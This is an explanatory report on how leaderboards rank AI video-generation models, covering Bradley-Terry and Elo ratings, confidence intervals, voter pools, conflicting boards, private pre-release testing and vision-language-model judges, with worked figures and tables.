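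| Model | Votes won | Share won | Strength (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1.50 |
| B | 100 of 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| D | 55 of 100 | 55% | 0.81 |
| C | 85 of 200 | 42.5% | 0.67 |

D has a higher share of wins than B, but all its wins came against C, the weakest model, so Bradley-Terry ranks it below B. The strengths also predict results between models that never met. For example, A should beat C in 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67) = 69% of votes. An arena with 39 models has 741 possible pairings, but the method needs only enough votes to link every model to the others through some chain of opponents.

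The prediction for A and C depends on the assumption that one number can describe each model. Voters might prefer A to B for its faces, B to C for its camera movement, and C to A for its lighting. No set of strengths can represent this cycle, but the software will still return a ranking.

Evaluators also have to decide how to handle ties. Inbasekar and colleagues gave their raters no tie button, so anyone who saw no difference had to guess. If a fifth of the pairs are indistinguishable and model A wins 60% of the votes on the rest, guessing lowers its overall share to 58%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead use Rao and Kupper's extension of Bradley-Terry, in which i wins with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ), j wins with probability pⱼ / (θpᵢ + pⱼ), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If θ is 1.5 and the models are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of votes are ties.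 If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry.

### What a gap in points means

Arenas don't publish the strengths themselves. They convert them to the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. The version that Inbasekar and colleagues use is

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(p / average strength),

where the average is the geometric mean. The 1500 is only a reference point, and it drops out when one rating is subtracted from another:

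gap = 400 × log₁₀(pᵢ / pⱼ).

The ratio pᵢ / pⱼ is the odds that model i beats model j. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 60 / 40 = 1.5, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points.

To go the other way, from a gap to a share of votes, the formula is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)).

On 12 May 2026, the text-to-video board of Arena (2026), a public site for comparing AI models, had a ByteDance model first with 1457 points and an Alibaba model second with 1435. With a 22-point gap, the ByteDance model should win about 53% of votes between the two, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53. That is a real advantage for ByteDance if it holds, but someone making a single clip would hardly notice it.

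| Gap in points | Expected share for the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 22 | 53% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Score gaps are meaningful only within one board. Artificial Analysis sets Kling 3.0 at 1000 on its text-to-video boards, so a model that scores 1100 there isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 1400 on Arena.

The name "Elo" also causes confusion. Chess federations update a player's Elo rating after every game, so the order of games matters, whereas Arena, Artificial Analysis, and Inbasekar and colleagues fit all votes together and use only the Elo scale. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking systems in which game-by-game Elo depended heavily on the settings the user chose. Bradley-Terry was accurate when all models had the same number of comparisons,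 but could rank new models too high when they didn't. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the number of comparisons was uneven.

A new model's rating is unreliable when it has few votes. A model that wins 12 of its first 15 votes against an average opponent gets a rating 241 points above that opponent, although its true win rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), therefore requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on a leaderboard.

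### How certain is the gap?

A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because of chance in which votes were collected. For a share of votes s from n independent votes, the usual 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n). With 60 wins in 100 votes, that is 60% ± 9.6 points, or 50.4% to 69.6%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 3 to 144 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many votes.

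To estimate the uncertainty in a whole ranking, evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fit the ranking again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings gives its confidence interval. LMArena (now Arena) replaced this step with a direct formula, one of several changes that made its ranking code more than 30 times faster.

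Arena gave each of its top two models an interval of ±9 points in May. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the models is 22 ± 13 points. The lead is probably real but small, with the leader expected to win about 51% to 55% of votes against the second model.

Arena also turns the intervals into a rank spread, the best and worst place that a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one more than the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose upper end is above its own lower end. The ByteDance model's interval ran from 1448 to 1466 and the Alibaba model's from 1426 to 1444. These intervals didn't overlap, and each model had a spread of a single place. The third-place model's spread ran from third to eighth.

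Two months earlier, on 6 March, the top of the same Arena board was much less clear. Five models were within 15 points of one another. The first two had rank spreads of 1 to 6 and the other three had spreads of 1 to 8, so the votes did not establish a winner. The gap between first and second was 3 points, which means the first model would be expected to win only 50.4% of votes against the second.

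Even the rank spreads can be too narrow. With 39 models and a 95% interval for each, about two intervals should miss the true value by chance. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applied a stricter method, which limits the chance that any interval misses, to about 140,000 published Arena votes. Its rank spreads matched Arena's for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

### Why 100 votes may be worth 45

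All of these intervals treat votes as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose 100 votes between models A and B come from 20 prompts, with five people voting on each. If one of A's clips shows a waiter with three arms and all five people vote against it, those five votes all reflect one chance error.

The formula for similar prompts also applies to votes on the same prompt. If those votes have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 votes carry as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45 independent ones. The interval around 60% grows from ±10 points to ±14, so it now includes 50%, and a lead that was barely significant is no longer significant.

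Votes from the same rater are also not independent. Someone who loves warm light will favour the warmer model in every vote, so 50 votes from that person are weaker evidence than one vote each from 50 people. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena for language models, notes that resampling single votes can't account for people who vote repeatedly. Artificial Analysis says its intervals "may be slightly narrow" for these reasons.

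One remedy is to resample whole prompts or whole raters instead of single votes. If a prompt has five votes, they then enter or leave the sample together. This requires a reasonable number of prompts or raters, and a study with seven raters has too few to resample by rater.

Extra votes also can't make up for too few clips. If an evaluator has 50 prompts and one clip per prompt from each model, a thousand more votes will measure very precisely what people think of those clips, without showing whether another 50 from each model would get the same results.

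### Votes from the public

*GenAI Arena*, an early public platform, collected votes on image generation, image editing and text-to-video. It gathered just over 9,000 votes on 35 open models in seven months. Each vote compares two models, so each model received about 500 votes on average, half of what Arena now requires. Arena's text-to-video board alone had 420,893 votes in May 2026.

Anyone with an account can vote on Arena. The voter writes a prompt or uploads a picture, waits up to ten minutes, and receives two clips from unnamed models, usually 5 to 8 seconds long. The voter must view both before choosing, and can request only two such generations in 24 hours. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count.

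Until early 2026, voting took place on the chat service Discord, where members could also vote on clips made from other people's prompts. LMArena moved it to the web to reach more people, and warned that scores might shift as new kinds of prompts and more languages came in. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March, only the person who wrote a prompt votes on it. This removes much of the dependence between votes on the same prompt. The voter also knows exactly what they wanted, which no hired rater does, but nobody else checks whether the vote was careful.

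Public voting brings other problems that Arena has to correct afterwards:

- Some people click at random. In September 2025, Arena began to remove votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, and in January 2026 it extended its removal of duplicate votes to the video boards.
- Some people favour one side of the screen. In May 2026, Arena found a bias toward the model on the left in one type of vote and corrected for it on four boards, none of them for video. If each model appears on the left equally often, the bias doesn't help any of them, but it pulls every result toward 50%.
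- Some clips have sound and others don't, since Arena pairs models at random and not all of them produce audio. Part of a model's lead may therefore be the difference between sound and silence.

Arena doesn't pair all models equally often. New and leading models may appear more, and the software reweights votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. On the May board, an xAI model with 108,058 votes had an interval of ±7, and the second-place Alibaba model, with 6,266 votes, had ±9. If only a model's own votes mattered, the xAI model's interval should be about four times narrower, because it had 17 times as many votes. The reweighting may help explain why the difference was so small. Beyond a few thousand votes, more votes apparently add little precision on this board.

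Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names and then release one. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an interval of ±9, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average, by luck alone, and a developer will naturally choose that version. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it collects enough new votes after the release, and those votes should remove the error.

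### Votes from screened evaluators

Artificial Analysis also runs a public arena, but the public's votes don't count toward its video rankings. The rankings come from a large pool of private evaluators whom the company screens in advance. Each evaluator sees two clips at full size in one player and switches between them. The company randomises which clip appears on the left, and for clips with sound it asks evaluators to wear headphones.

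An evaluator can't vote until both clips have played for at least 8 seconds. This stops people from voting based on the first frame alone, but most clips in the test last 10 seconds, so evaluators may miss what happens in the last 2 seconds.

About one matchup in five is a quality check, a pair for which earlier evaluators strongly agreed on the answer. If an evaluator fails the checks, the company throws out all the votes from that session. In a session of 50 matchups, about ten would be checks, and someone clicking at random would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. The checks don't count toward the ratings, so about a fifth of the evaluators' work produces no data on the models.

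Evaluators also see short hints about what to look for, based on the prompt's use case, main capability and style. For a prompt about a whip pan, the hint might direct attention to the camera movement. Hints make votes more consistent, but the votes then reflect less of what viewers would prefer on their own. Without the hint, a viewer might have missed the camera movement and picked the other clip for its lighting.

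The two methods therefore measure somewhat different things. Arena records which result people prefer for their own requests, while Artificial Analysis records which clip careful, guided viewers judge better for someone else's prompt. A company choosing a model for its customers to play with might trust Arena more, and a studio might prefer Artificial Analysis. Neither publishes evidence that would show which is more accurate, such as votes from both groups on the same clips.

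### Seven people and 2,696 votes

Small studies can report details that arenas rarely do, such as how often raters agree. In the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, seven raters cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs of clips, generated by six models from 50 prompts. The raters didn't know the models' names or how many there were, and the software randomized which clip appeared on the left. Raters saw a short summary of the prompt and could open the full text.

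Besides the average agreement of 66.9% between any two raters, the study reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that takes chance into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The study's alpha was 0.273. With two choices, raters would disagree about 50% of the time by chance, so 66.9% agreement should give an alpha of about 0.34. The reported value is probably lower because the 66.9% is an average over pairs of raters, while alpha gives more weight to raters who voted a lot.

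One rater, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. If this person is typical, two people with the same taste would also agree about 90% of the time. Different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time, so most of their disagreement would come from different preferences rather than carelessness or close calls. But an expert who helped design the study may be more consistent than most people, and may have remembered some clips.

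| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Expected share of votes against Veo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1595–1635 | – |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1552–1592 | 44% |
| Wan v2.2 | 1518 | 1500–1538 | 37% |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1460–1500 | 31% |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1462 | 1443–1482 | 29% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1333–1376 | 18% |

Inbasekar and colleagues sort the models into three tiers, with Veo and Kling at the top, Wan 2.1 1.3B at the bottom and the rest between. They say the order within a tier isn't statistically significant because the intervals overlap. In their table, however, Veo's interval lies just above Kling's, and Wan v2.2's lies well above Hunyuan's.

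Their caution is still justified, but for a different reason. They computed the intervals by resampling individual votes, but the 2,696 votes cover only 750 pairs of clips, and three people cast 83% of the votes, so the true intervals must be wider. The 42-point gap between Veo and Kling is based on 50 pairs of clips that a handful of people watched, and a different 50 prompts might reverse the order. The gap of more than 100 points between Wan 2.1 1.3B and the next model is much more reliable.

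### How can raters disagree and the ranking still hold?

An agreement rate of 67% is what one would expect if most pairs of clips had a fairly clear favourite. If four out of five viewers prefer the same clip, two viewers picked at random will agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

A ranking can be stable even when agreement between voters is close to chance. If 60% of voters prefer model A to model B on any given pair of clips, two voters will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance. But if 101 people vote independently, A will win the majority about 98% of the time, because individual preferences largely cancel out and leave the small tilt toward A. This is why a large arena can separate models that no single viewer could reliably tell apart.

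The meaning of a ranking depends on why voters disagree. If model A wins 60% of votes against model B, the ranking shows a gap of 70 points, and more votes would confirm that gap whatever the reason for the split. Every voter might pick A 60% of the time, depending on the clips, in which case A is the better choice for everybody. Or 60% of voters might always pick A because they like realistic light, while the other 40% always pick B because they like strong colours. A is then the wrong choice for two people in five, and a leaderboard with a different mix of voters could rank B first.

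Evaluators can distinguish these two cases by looking at repeated votes from the same people, but not from vote totals alone. A person would often switch sides from one prompt to the next in the first case but not in the second. Evaluators can check this if they keep an anonymous label for each rater, as Inbasekar and colleagues did, but readers can't check it from the published ranking alone.

### Can training make raters agree?

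Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. If the question is which clip has better "motion quality", one person may look for smooth movement and another for a lot of it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed a protocol called T2VHE to reduce this kind of disagreement. They surveyed 89 papers and found that only eight had trained raters whom the researchers recruited themselves, and only two had checked how well those raters agreed.

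T2VHE has raters judge videos on six criteria: video quality, consistency over time, motion, match with the text, ethics and overall preference. For each criterion, raters read a definition and two or three points to consider, with an example and an explanation of the right answer. For motion, the points are whether movement is fluid and obeys physics, and whether there is a suitable amount of it.

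To test the training, the researchers compared three groups of raters on pairs of clips from five models: experienced workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, untrained raters recruited by a laboratory, and trained raters recruited the same way. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | Untrained raters with crowd workers | Trained raters with crowd workers | Crowd workers with each other |
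|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Consistency over time | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
| Match with the text | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethics | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Overall preference | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

Agreement rose on every question. The trained raters ranked the five models in the same order as the crowd workers, while the untrained raters didn't. A laboratory can therefore use its own recruits if it trains them first. But the crowd workers had received the same training, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary audience would agree with either group.

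Even after rater training, alpha for overall preference was only about 0.28, almost the same as the 0.273 that Inbasekar and colleagues found with different models and raters. These are only two studies, but they suggest that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference that instructions won't remove. Training helps more when the question has something like a right answer.

T2VHE also reduces the votes needed. The number of model pairings grows quickly, from 10 for five models to 45 for ten. The protocol first sorts the pairs of clips by automatic scores, so that raters begin with 200 pairs that seem about equally matched. It then updates its estimates of the models' strengths after each batch of votes and tends to skip pairs whose models are far apart. Voting stops once the order has stayed the same for several batches. On average, raters judged 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs,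 which gave the same ranking as judging all of them.

Skipping comparisons makes the gaps between scores less precise. Gen2, the strongest of the five models, was so far ahead that the software skipped many of its comparisons, which left its score with the widest interval. The results showed that Gen2 was first, but not precisely by how much. That is enough to choose the best model, but not to decide whether it is worth a higher price.

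## Why do leaderboards name different winners?

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first for image-to-video on Arena, while MiniMax H3, an open model from China, ranked first on both Artificial Analysis's ranking with sound and SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. The rankings conflict less than this suggests, because the leaderboards did not all include the same models.

### One task on three boards

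The table shows image-to-video scores, with 95% intervals where the board gives them. The scores come from Arena (2026), as of 1 December, and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, as of late October. SuperCLUE's ranking of 23 October comes from a press report, 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). A dash means the source gives no score for the model, or the model was outside Arena's top 15.

| Model | Arena | Artificial Analysis, with sound | SuperCLUE |
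|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1510 | – | – |
| Kling 4.0 | 1498 | – | – |
| MiniMax H3 | 1495 | 1140 ± 16 | 71.46 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1495 | 1138 ± 17 | 64.63 |
| FLUX 3 Max | – | 1138 ± 15 | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1488 | 1132 ± 17 | 67.38 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1483 | 1127 ± 16 | 66.63 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1453 | 1067 ± 17 | 65.79 |

Five models appear in all three columns. Arena and Artificial Analysis rank them in the same order, apart from a tie on Arena between H3 and Seedance 2.5. Two boards that ranked five models at random would match this closely about once in 60 tries. SuperCLUE ranks the other four models in the same order but puts Seedance 2.5 last instead of second.

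Text-to-video is harder to compare because the available results are further apart in time. On 1 December, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Arena with 1541 points, followed by two older versions of the same model (1514 and 1511) and Kling 4.0 (1505). On Artificial Analysis, Utopai X was second with 1150 points in late September, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), a promotional article about the film studio that made the model. Utopai X is not in Arena's top 15.

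Each leaderboard sets its own reference point, so a score of 1541 on one can't be compared with 1150 on another, and a percentage of a score means nothing. Arena's page lists H3 at 95% of the leading text-to-video score, but if Arena added 1000 points to every model's score, that figure would rise to 97% with no change in the votes. The useful figure is the 85-point gap, which means H3 would win about 38% of votes against the leader.

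### Which models are on the board

Google announced Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November, and Arena dates its Kling 4.0 entry 3 November, so neither could have been in a ranking from October. Without them, H3 and Seedance 2.5 tie for first place on Arena's image-to-video board, and the disagreement about the winner mostly disappears.

Rankings also change within a few months. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 debuted in the top three of Arena's video ranking in the first week of September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-November, IT之家 listed it eighth.

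Versions of a model with nearly the same name can also rank very differently. On Artificial Analysis, FLUX 3 Max is second for image-to-video and FLUX 3 is eighth, 52 points lower. Arena lists a model called FLUX 3 Video in 12th place. Someone who reads that "FLUX" is second in the world needs to know which version that means.

Companies can also create a new competitor by training an existing model further. The film studio Utopai made Utopai X this way from MiniMax H3, and 机器之心 reports that it beat the original on seven of Artificial Analysis's ten capabilities. Artificial Analysis accepts only services that are or will be open to the public and that it considers significant to the industry, and it decides how many variants of one model to list. Arena's top three places for text-to-video all went to versions of Omni Flash, so a rule of one version per family would have moved Kling 4.0 from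 fourth to second.

### Ties that look like rankings

H3 is first on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board, but the votes don't show that it is better than any of the next five models, whose ranges of plausible ranks also include first place. H3 leads the second model by two points, so it would win about 50.3% of votes between them.

When models have similar ratings, price is a better reason to choose one than rank. FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 are both rated 1138, but a minute of video costs $2.55 with FLUX 3 Max and $34.12 with Seedance 2.5.

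Arena's December pages show no intervals, but older ones give an idea of their size. On 6 March, the leader on the image-to-video board of Arena (2026) had 1404 ± 6 points and the second-placed model had 1402 ± 12. On Arena's March video boards, most models with under 7,000 votes had intervals of ±11 to ±17 points. If Omni 1.2 Flash and the model behind it each had ±15 in December, the error on the gap between them would be about ±21. Omni's 27-point lead in text-to-video would then probably be real, while its 12-point lead in image-to-video could easily be due to chance.

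SuperCLUE gives models less than one point apart the same place, so Seedance 2.5 (64.63) and Kling V3 Pro (64.06) both came third. It ranks only Chinese models and lists foreign ones, including those from Google and xAI, for reference without a place. A headline could therefore cite Wan 3.0 as second, although Omni 1.1 Flash scored higher.

### Sound on or off

Artificial Analysis ranks models separately for clips with sound and silent clips, and the results can differ a lot. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 tied at 1211 points on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. On the silent board, HappyHorse led by 84 points (1357 to 1273), enough to win about 62% of votes between the two. Kling 3.0 trailed Seedance by only 23 points without sound but by 118 with it.

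The simplest explanation is that voters liked Seedance's sound. The two boards may differ in other ways too, since the company now uses separate prompts for each, but the change is large enough to affect any choice between the models. The silent board is the better guide for someone who will replace the soundtrack anyway.

Arena ranks clips with and without sound together, and sound can raise a model's position. In December's text-to-video ranking, Google's Veo 3 Fast is 19th with sound and 27th without. In image-to-video, it is 24th with sound and 34th without. Veo 3 also ranks higher with sound in both tasks.

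Sound may help explain why Arena and Artificial Analysis earlier ranked Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse differently. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 narrowly led HappyHorse on Arena for both text-to-video and image-to-video, while HappyHorse led in three of four categories on Artificial Analysis.

### Length and resolution

Artificial Analysis asks for 10-second clips at 1080p and accepts shorter or lower-resolution clips from models that can't produce them. Clips on Arena usually last 5 to 8 seconds. If a character's face starts to change after eight seconds, the model loses votes on Artificial Analysis but usually not on Arena, because the clip has already ended.

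Leaderboards also test models at different resolutions. Arena tests Seedance 2.5 at 720p, which has fewer than half as many pixels as 1080p. Resolution affects rank in Arena's image-to-video list, where Grok Imagine Video is 15th at 720p and 19th at 480p. That difference is modest, but four places can affect whether a model gets a headline.

### Different voters and different prompts

Arena's voters judge videos made from their own requests, while Artificial Analysis uses screened evaluators, who judge videos made from prompts written to be difficult. Both leaderboards ranked the five models they share in the same order, which suggests that these differences mattered little at the top in autumn 2026. The two groups of voters were also less distinct until recently, because in late October Artificial Analysis's ratings for silent image-to-video still included public votes cast before January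 2026. The company no longer counts any public votes.

Changing the prompts can change a ranking even if no model changes. In late October, Artificial Analysis announced a new image-to-video prompt set covering the same use cases and capabilities as its text-to-video test. The mix of prompts could matter for Utopai X, which ranked first on physics and on matching sound to picture but second on lighting, camera control and overall, so a test with more camera prompts would favour another model.

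SuperCLUE's total is the plain average of two scores, one for basic ability and one for applications. Wan 3.0 scored slightly higher than H3 on basic ability (68.51 to 67.10) but much lower on applications (64.75 to 75.82). Wan would overtake H3 only if basic ability counted for more than about 89% of the total, so H3 would stay ahead under most other weightings. But its lead depends on what SuperCLUE counts as an application, and someone with a different use in mind could get a different result.

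### Refused prompts

SuperCLUE scored a model zero on any prompt for which it produced no usable clip. 快科技 reports that this affected Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6, which ran into limits on showing real people, caps on length, or content moderation.

The rule could explain why Seedance fell from second place to last among the five shared models. If Seedance had matched H3's average of 71.46 on the prompts it completed, zeros on about 10% of the prompts would lower its score to the 64.63 it actually got. The report doesn't give the number of zeros, so this shows only that a fairly small number would be enough.

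A pairwise vote needs two clips, so a refusal normally produces no vote and doesn't lower the model's rating. SuperCLUE scores refusals as zero. Neither treatment is right for everyone. The zeros are useful to a company that animates photographs of its staff, which should care a great deal if a model won't show real people. For a company that makes adverts with cartoon animals, they can make a good model look mediocre.

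Leaderboards can have very different rules for models that limit clip length. If a prompt asks for 15 seconds and the model can only make 10, SuperCLUE may record a zero, while Artificial Analysis would accept the 10-second clip.

The most useful report would give both the share of prompts a model completed and its score on those prompts. *MSBench* does this for videos with missing shots.

### What a vote leaves out

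On every voting leaderboard, voters can only react to what they notice. A voter watching a charming waiter's face won't mark the clip down if the coffee he pours never rises in the cup. Voters also can't measure a ball's acceleration by eye, and they may not know whether an instructional clip has its facts right.

A ranking can reverse when voters miss errors. Suppose model A makes a physical error in 30% of its clips and model B in 10%. If a voter notices an error in only one of two clips, the other clip wins. Otherwise, A wins 60% of the votes because it looks better. If voters noticed every error, A would get about 47% of the votes and lose. If they noticed a quarter of the errors, A would get about 57% and win.

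It is hard to say how often voters miss errors in video, but *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied the problem in text. It compared people's overall preferences for language-model answers with specific faults in those answers. The preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and people's judgments of how many errors an answer contained depended partly on how assertive it sounded. Attractive lighting might similarly affect how many errors voters notice in a video, though the study didn't test that.

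Grok Imagine Video, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2 scored within three points of one another on the corrected version of Physics-IQ, a physics test. But on Arena's image-to-video board, which ranks models by votes, Grok at 720p was 15th of 51 models in December, HunyuanVideo was 43rd and Wan 2.2 was 46th.

This means an engineer who needs realistic collisions can learn very little from a model's place on Arena. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, though. Physics-IQ covers only small filmed experiments, and people asking for a birthday greeting or a car chase have good reasons to prefer Grok.

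### Do private tests favour large developers?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused LMArena (now Arena) of running its text leaderboard in a way that favoured large developers. A few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also argued that the largest developers received far more of the voting data, which those developers could use to tune their models to the leaderboard.

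LMArena disputed the paper's simulations and replied that testing before release was open to every developer. It argued that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more versions. This answers the accusation of favouritism better than that of bias. Even if everyone may test 27 versions, a laboratory that can afford to train only one gets a single score, while the best of 27 scores benefits from luck.

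If 27 equally good versions were tested, each with an interval of ±15 points, luck would add about 15 points to the highest score until votes cast after the release corrected it. That is larger than Omni 1.2 Flash's lead for image-to-video on Arena and about half of its lead for text-to-video.

Some private testing seems to happen on the video leaderboards. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that Arena marked the results of its two leading models, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse, as preliminary, its label for scores from before a release. Artificial Analysis also tests some services before they open to the public. Public rankings omit versions that a developer tried and dropped, so outsiders can't count them.

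The charge about data is easier to check, because Arena's boards of 6 March list the number of votes for each model. The table compares each group's share of the 37 models with its share of the votes. Each vote is between two models and counts once for each.

| Group | Text-to-video: models | Text-to-video: votes | Image-to-video: models | Image-to-video: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24% | 29% | 24% | 25% |
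| Models with open licences | 16% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Open models got a smaller share of votes than of entries in text-to-video, but not in image-to-video. Google's share of votes was roughly proportional to its nine entries. The text-to-video gap could also come from how long each model had been on the board, so these figures only weakly support the charge. They do show that a company gets more data mainly by having more models on the board, and large developers can afford more models.

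## Can a vision-language model replace the human rater?

The 2,696 votes that Inbasekar and colleagues collected took people at least seven and a half hours. Gemma 4, an open vision-language model, answered roughly 47,000 questions about the same 300 clips in about five hours on eight GPUs. Anyone can run such a judge again when a new video model comes out, but its answers also have to match what people would say. The evidence that they do is good when the judge ranks models that differ clearly, and much weaker when it picks the better of two clips.

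### General judges and reward models

A general judge is an ordinary VLM, such as Gemini or Qwen. It receives frames from a clip, along with a rubric that lists what to check and what each mark means. It needs no training for the job, and evaluators can judge something else just by rewriting the rubric. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general judge to test models that let a user steer a scene over several turns. If the user asks for rain, the VLM answers five yes-or-no questions, with a point for each yes: whether anything changed, whether the requested event happened, whether it finished, whether the details are right, and whether the clip is free of anomalies.

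A reward model is a network that developers train on human votes or ratings until it outputs a number, r, for a prompt and a clip. When the training data are votes, the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form:

P(people prefer clip 1 to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If clip 1 scores 1.2 and clip 2 scores 0.1, the formula predicts that 75% of people will prefer clip 1. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the votes as closely as possible.

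VideoReward, the model that *VideoGPA* used to estimate human preferences, was trained on about 182,000 comparisons. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. VideoScore2 was trained on about 27,000 rated clips and writes out its reasoning before scoring. Some benchmarks, such as *WBENCH*, use a reward model (in this case HPSv3) alongside VLM questions.

A reward model is convenient because it needs no rubric, but it can fail on clips unlike those it was trained on. *MSBench* compared two ways of scoring physics on 218 human-rated clips, using an automatic scorer that Bansal and colleagues had trained on human ratings and a general VLM with a checklist of typical failures. The trained scorer's correlation with the human ratings was −0.03, and the general VLM's was 0.31, which is also poor. The trained scorer's training data probably didn't include cinematic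 videos with several shots.

### How WorldJen's judge works

WorldJen, the benchmark by Inbasekar and colleagues, uses Gemini 3 Flash as a general judge. For the waiter clip, it would work like this:

1. Gemini writes the ten graded questions for each of the 16 criteria, skipping any that don't apply, such as human bodies in a landscape.
2. Software picks frames from the clip. For criteria that need an overall view, such as prompt alignment, composition and colour, it takes 32 frames spread evenly over the clip. For the consistency of subjects and scenes, it takes 16. For physics, smoothness, flicker and human bodies, it takes every fifth frame from roughly the first two seconds, about 12 in all.
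3. Gemini receives the frames and the questions for one criterion, and answers each question with a mark and a short justification.
4. The ten marks are averaged into one score for the criterion, and the criteria into one score for the clip.
5. Software compares the clips that the six models made from the same prompt. The clip with the higher average wins, whatever the margin, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into ratings.

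Counting wins and ignoring margins can change how models rank. LTX-2 has a higher average score than Wan v2.2 (4.10 against 4.07), but Wan has the higher rating (1509 against 1504) because it won slightly more often.

The choice of frames matters more. If the waiter pours correctly for three seconds and then sets the pot down through the table, the physics score won't reflect the error, because none of the frames for that criterion come from the second half of the clip. A flash that lasts a single frame is also likely to fall between two sampled frames. Inbasekar and colleagues defend the short window because they say motion faults show most at the start of an action. The window also treats Veo's eight-second clips and the other models' five-second clips alike. But their physics scores cover only the opening seconds of each clip.

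### Matching the human order of six models

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the human votes did. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But Inbasekar and colleagues claim only that the judge found the same three tiers as the voters, with two models at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom.

Their stated reason is that any method that sorts the models into the right tiers would get a perfect correlation. That isn't quite right, because twelve different orders fit the three tiers and only one of them matches the human order exactly. But even the worst of the twelve would have a correlation of 0.71, so most of the high correlation comes from the tiers.

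A better reason for caution is that the exact match didn't recur when Inbasekar and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation. Gemini's answers vary from one request to the next, and in the second run Hunyuan v1.5 moved ahead of LTX-2, leaving 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the human order. Other judges gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on 20 of the 50 prompts, reproduced the human order exactly. Gemma 4 produced the same tiers but ordered the middle three models differently and rated the top two as equal.

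So a VLM can distinguish strong, middling and weak models, at least when they range from Google's commercial system down to a small open model. The results on these six models are little evidence of how well it would distinguish the closely matched leaders of a current leaderboard.

### Physics lowest, colour highest

The table gives Gemini's scores on nine of the 16 criteria. The last column shows how well Claude's ranking of the six models on each criterion matches Gemini's, based on the 20 prompts that both judged.

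| Criterion | Average of six models | Range across models | Rank correlation with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical mechanics | 3.07 | 2.73–3.45 | 0.89 |
| Inertia | 3.09 | 2.72–3.31 | 0.60 |
| Human bodies | 3.65 | 2.94–4.15 | 0.49 |
| Lighting | 3.88 | 3.47–4.14 | 0.83 |
| Smoothness of motion | 4.10 | 3.60–4.47 | 0.84 |
| Object permanence | 4.16 | 3.70–4.41 | 0.37 |
| Following the prompt | 4.21 | 3.90–4.53 | 0.94 |
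| Composition | 4.56 | 4.31–4.68 | −0.03 |
| Colour | 4.74 | 4.59–4.86 | 0.83 |

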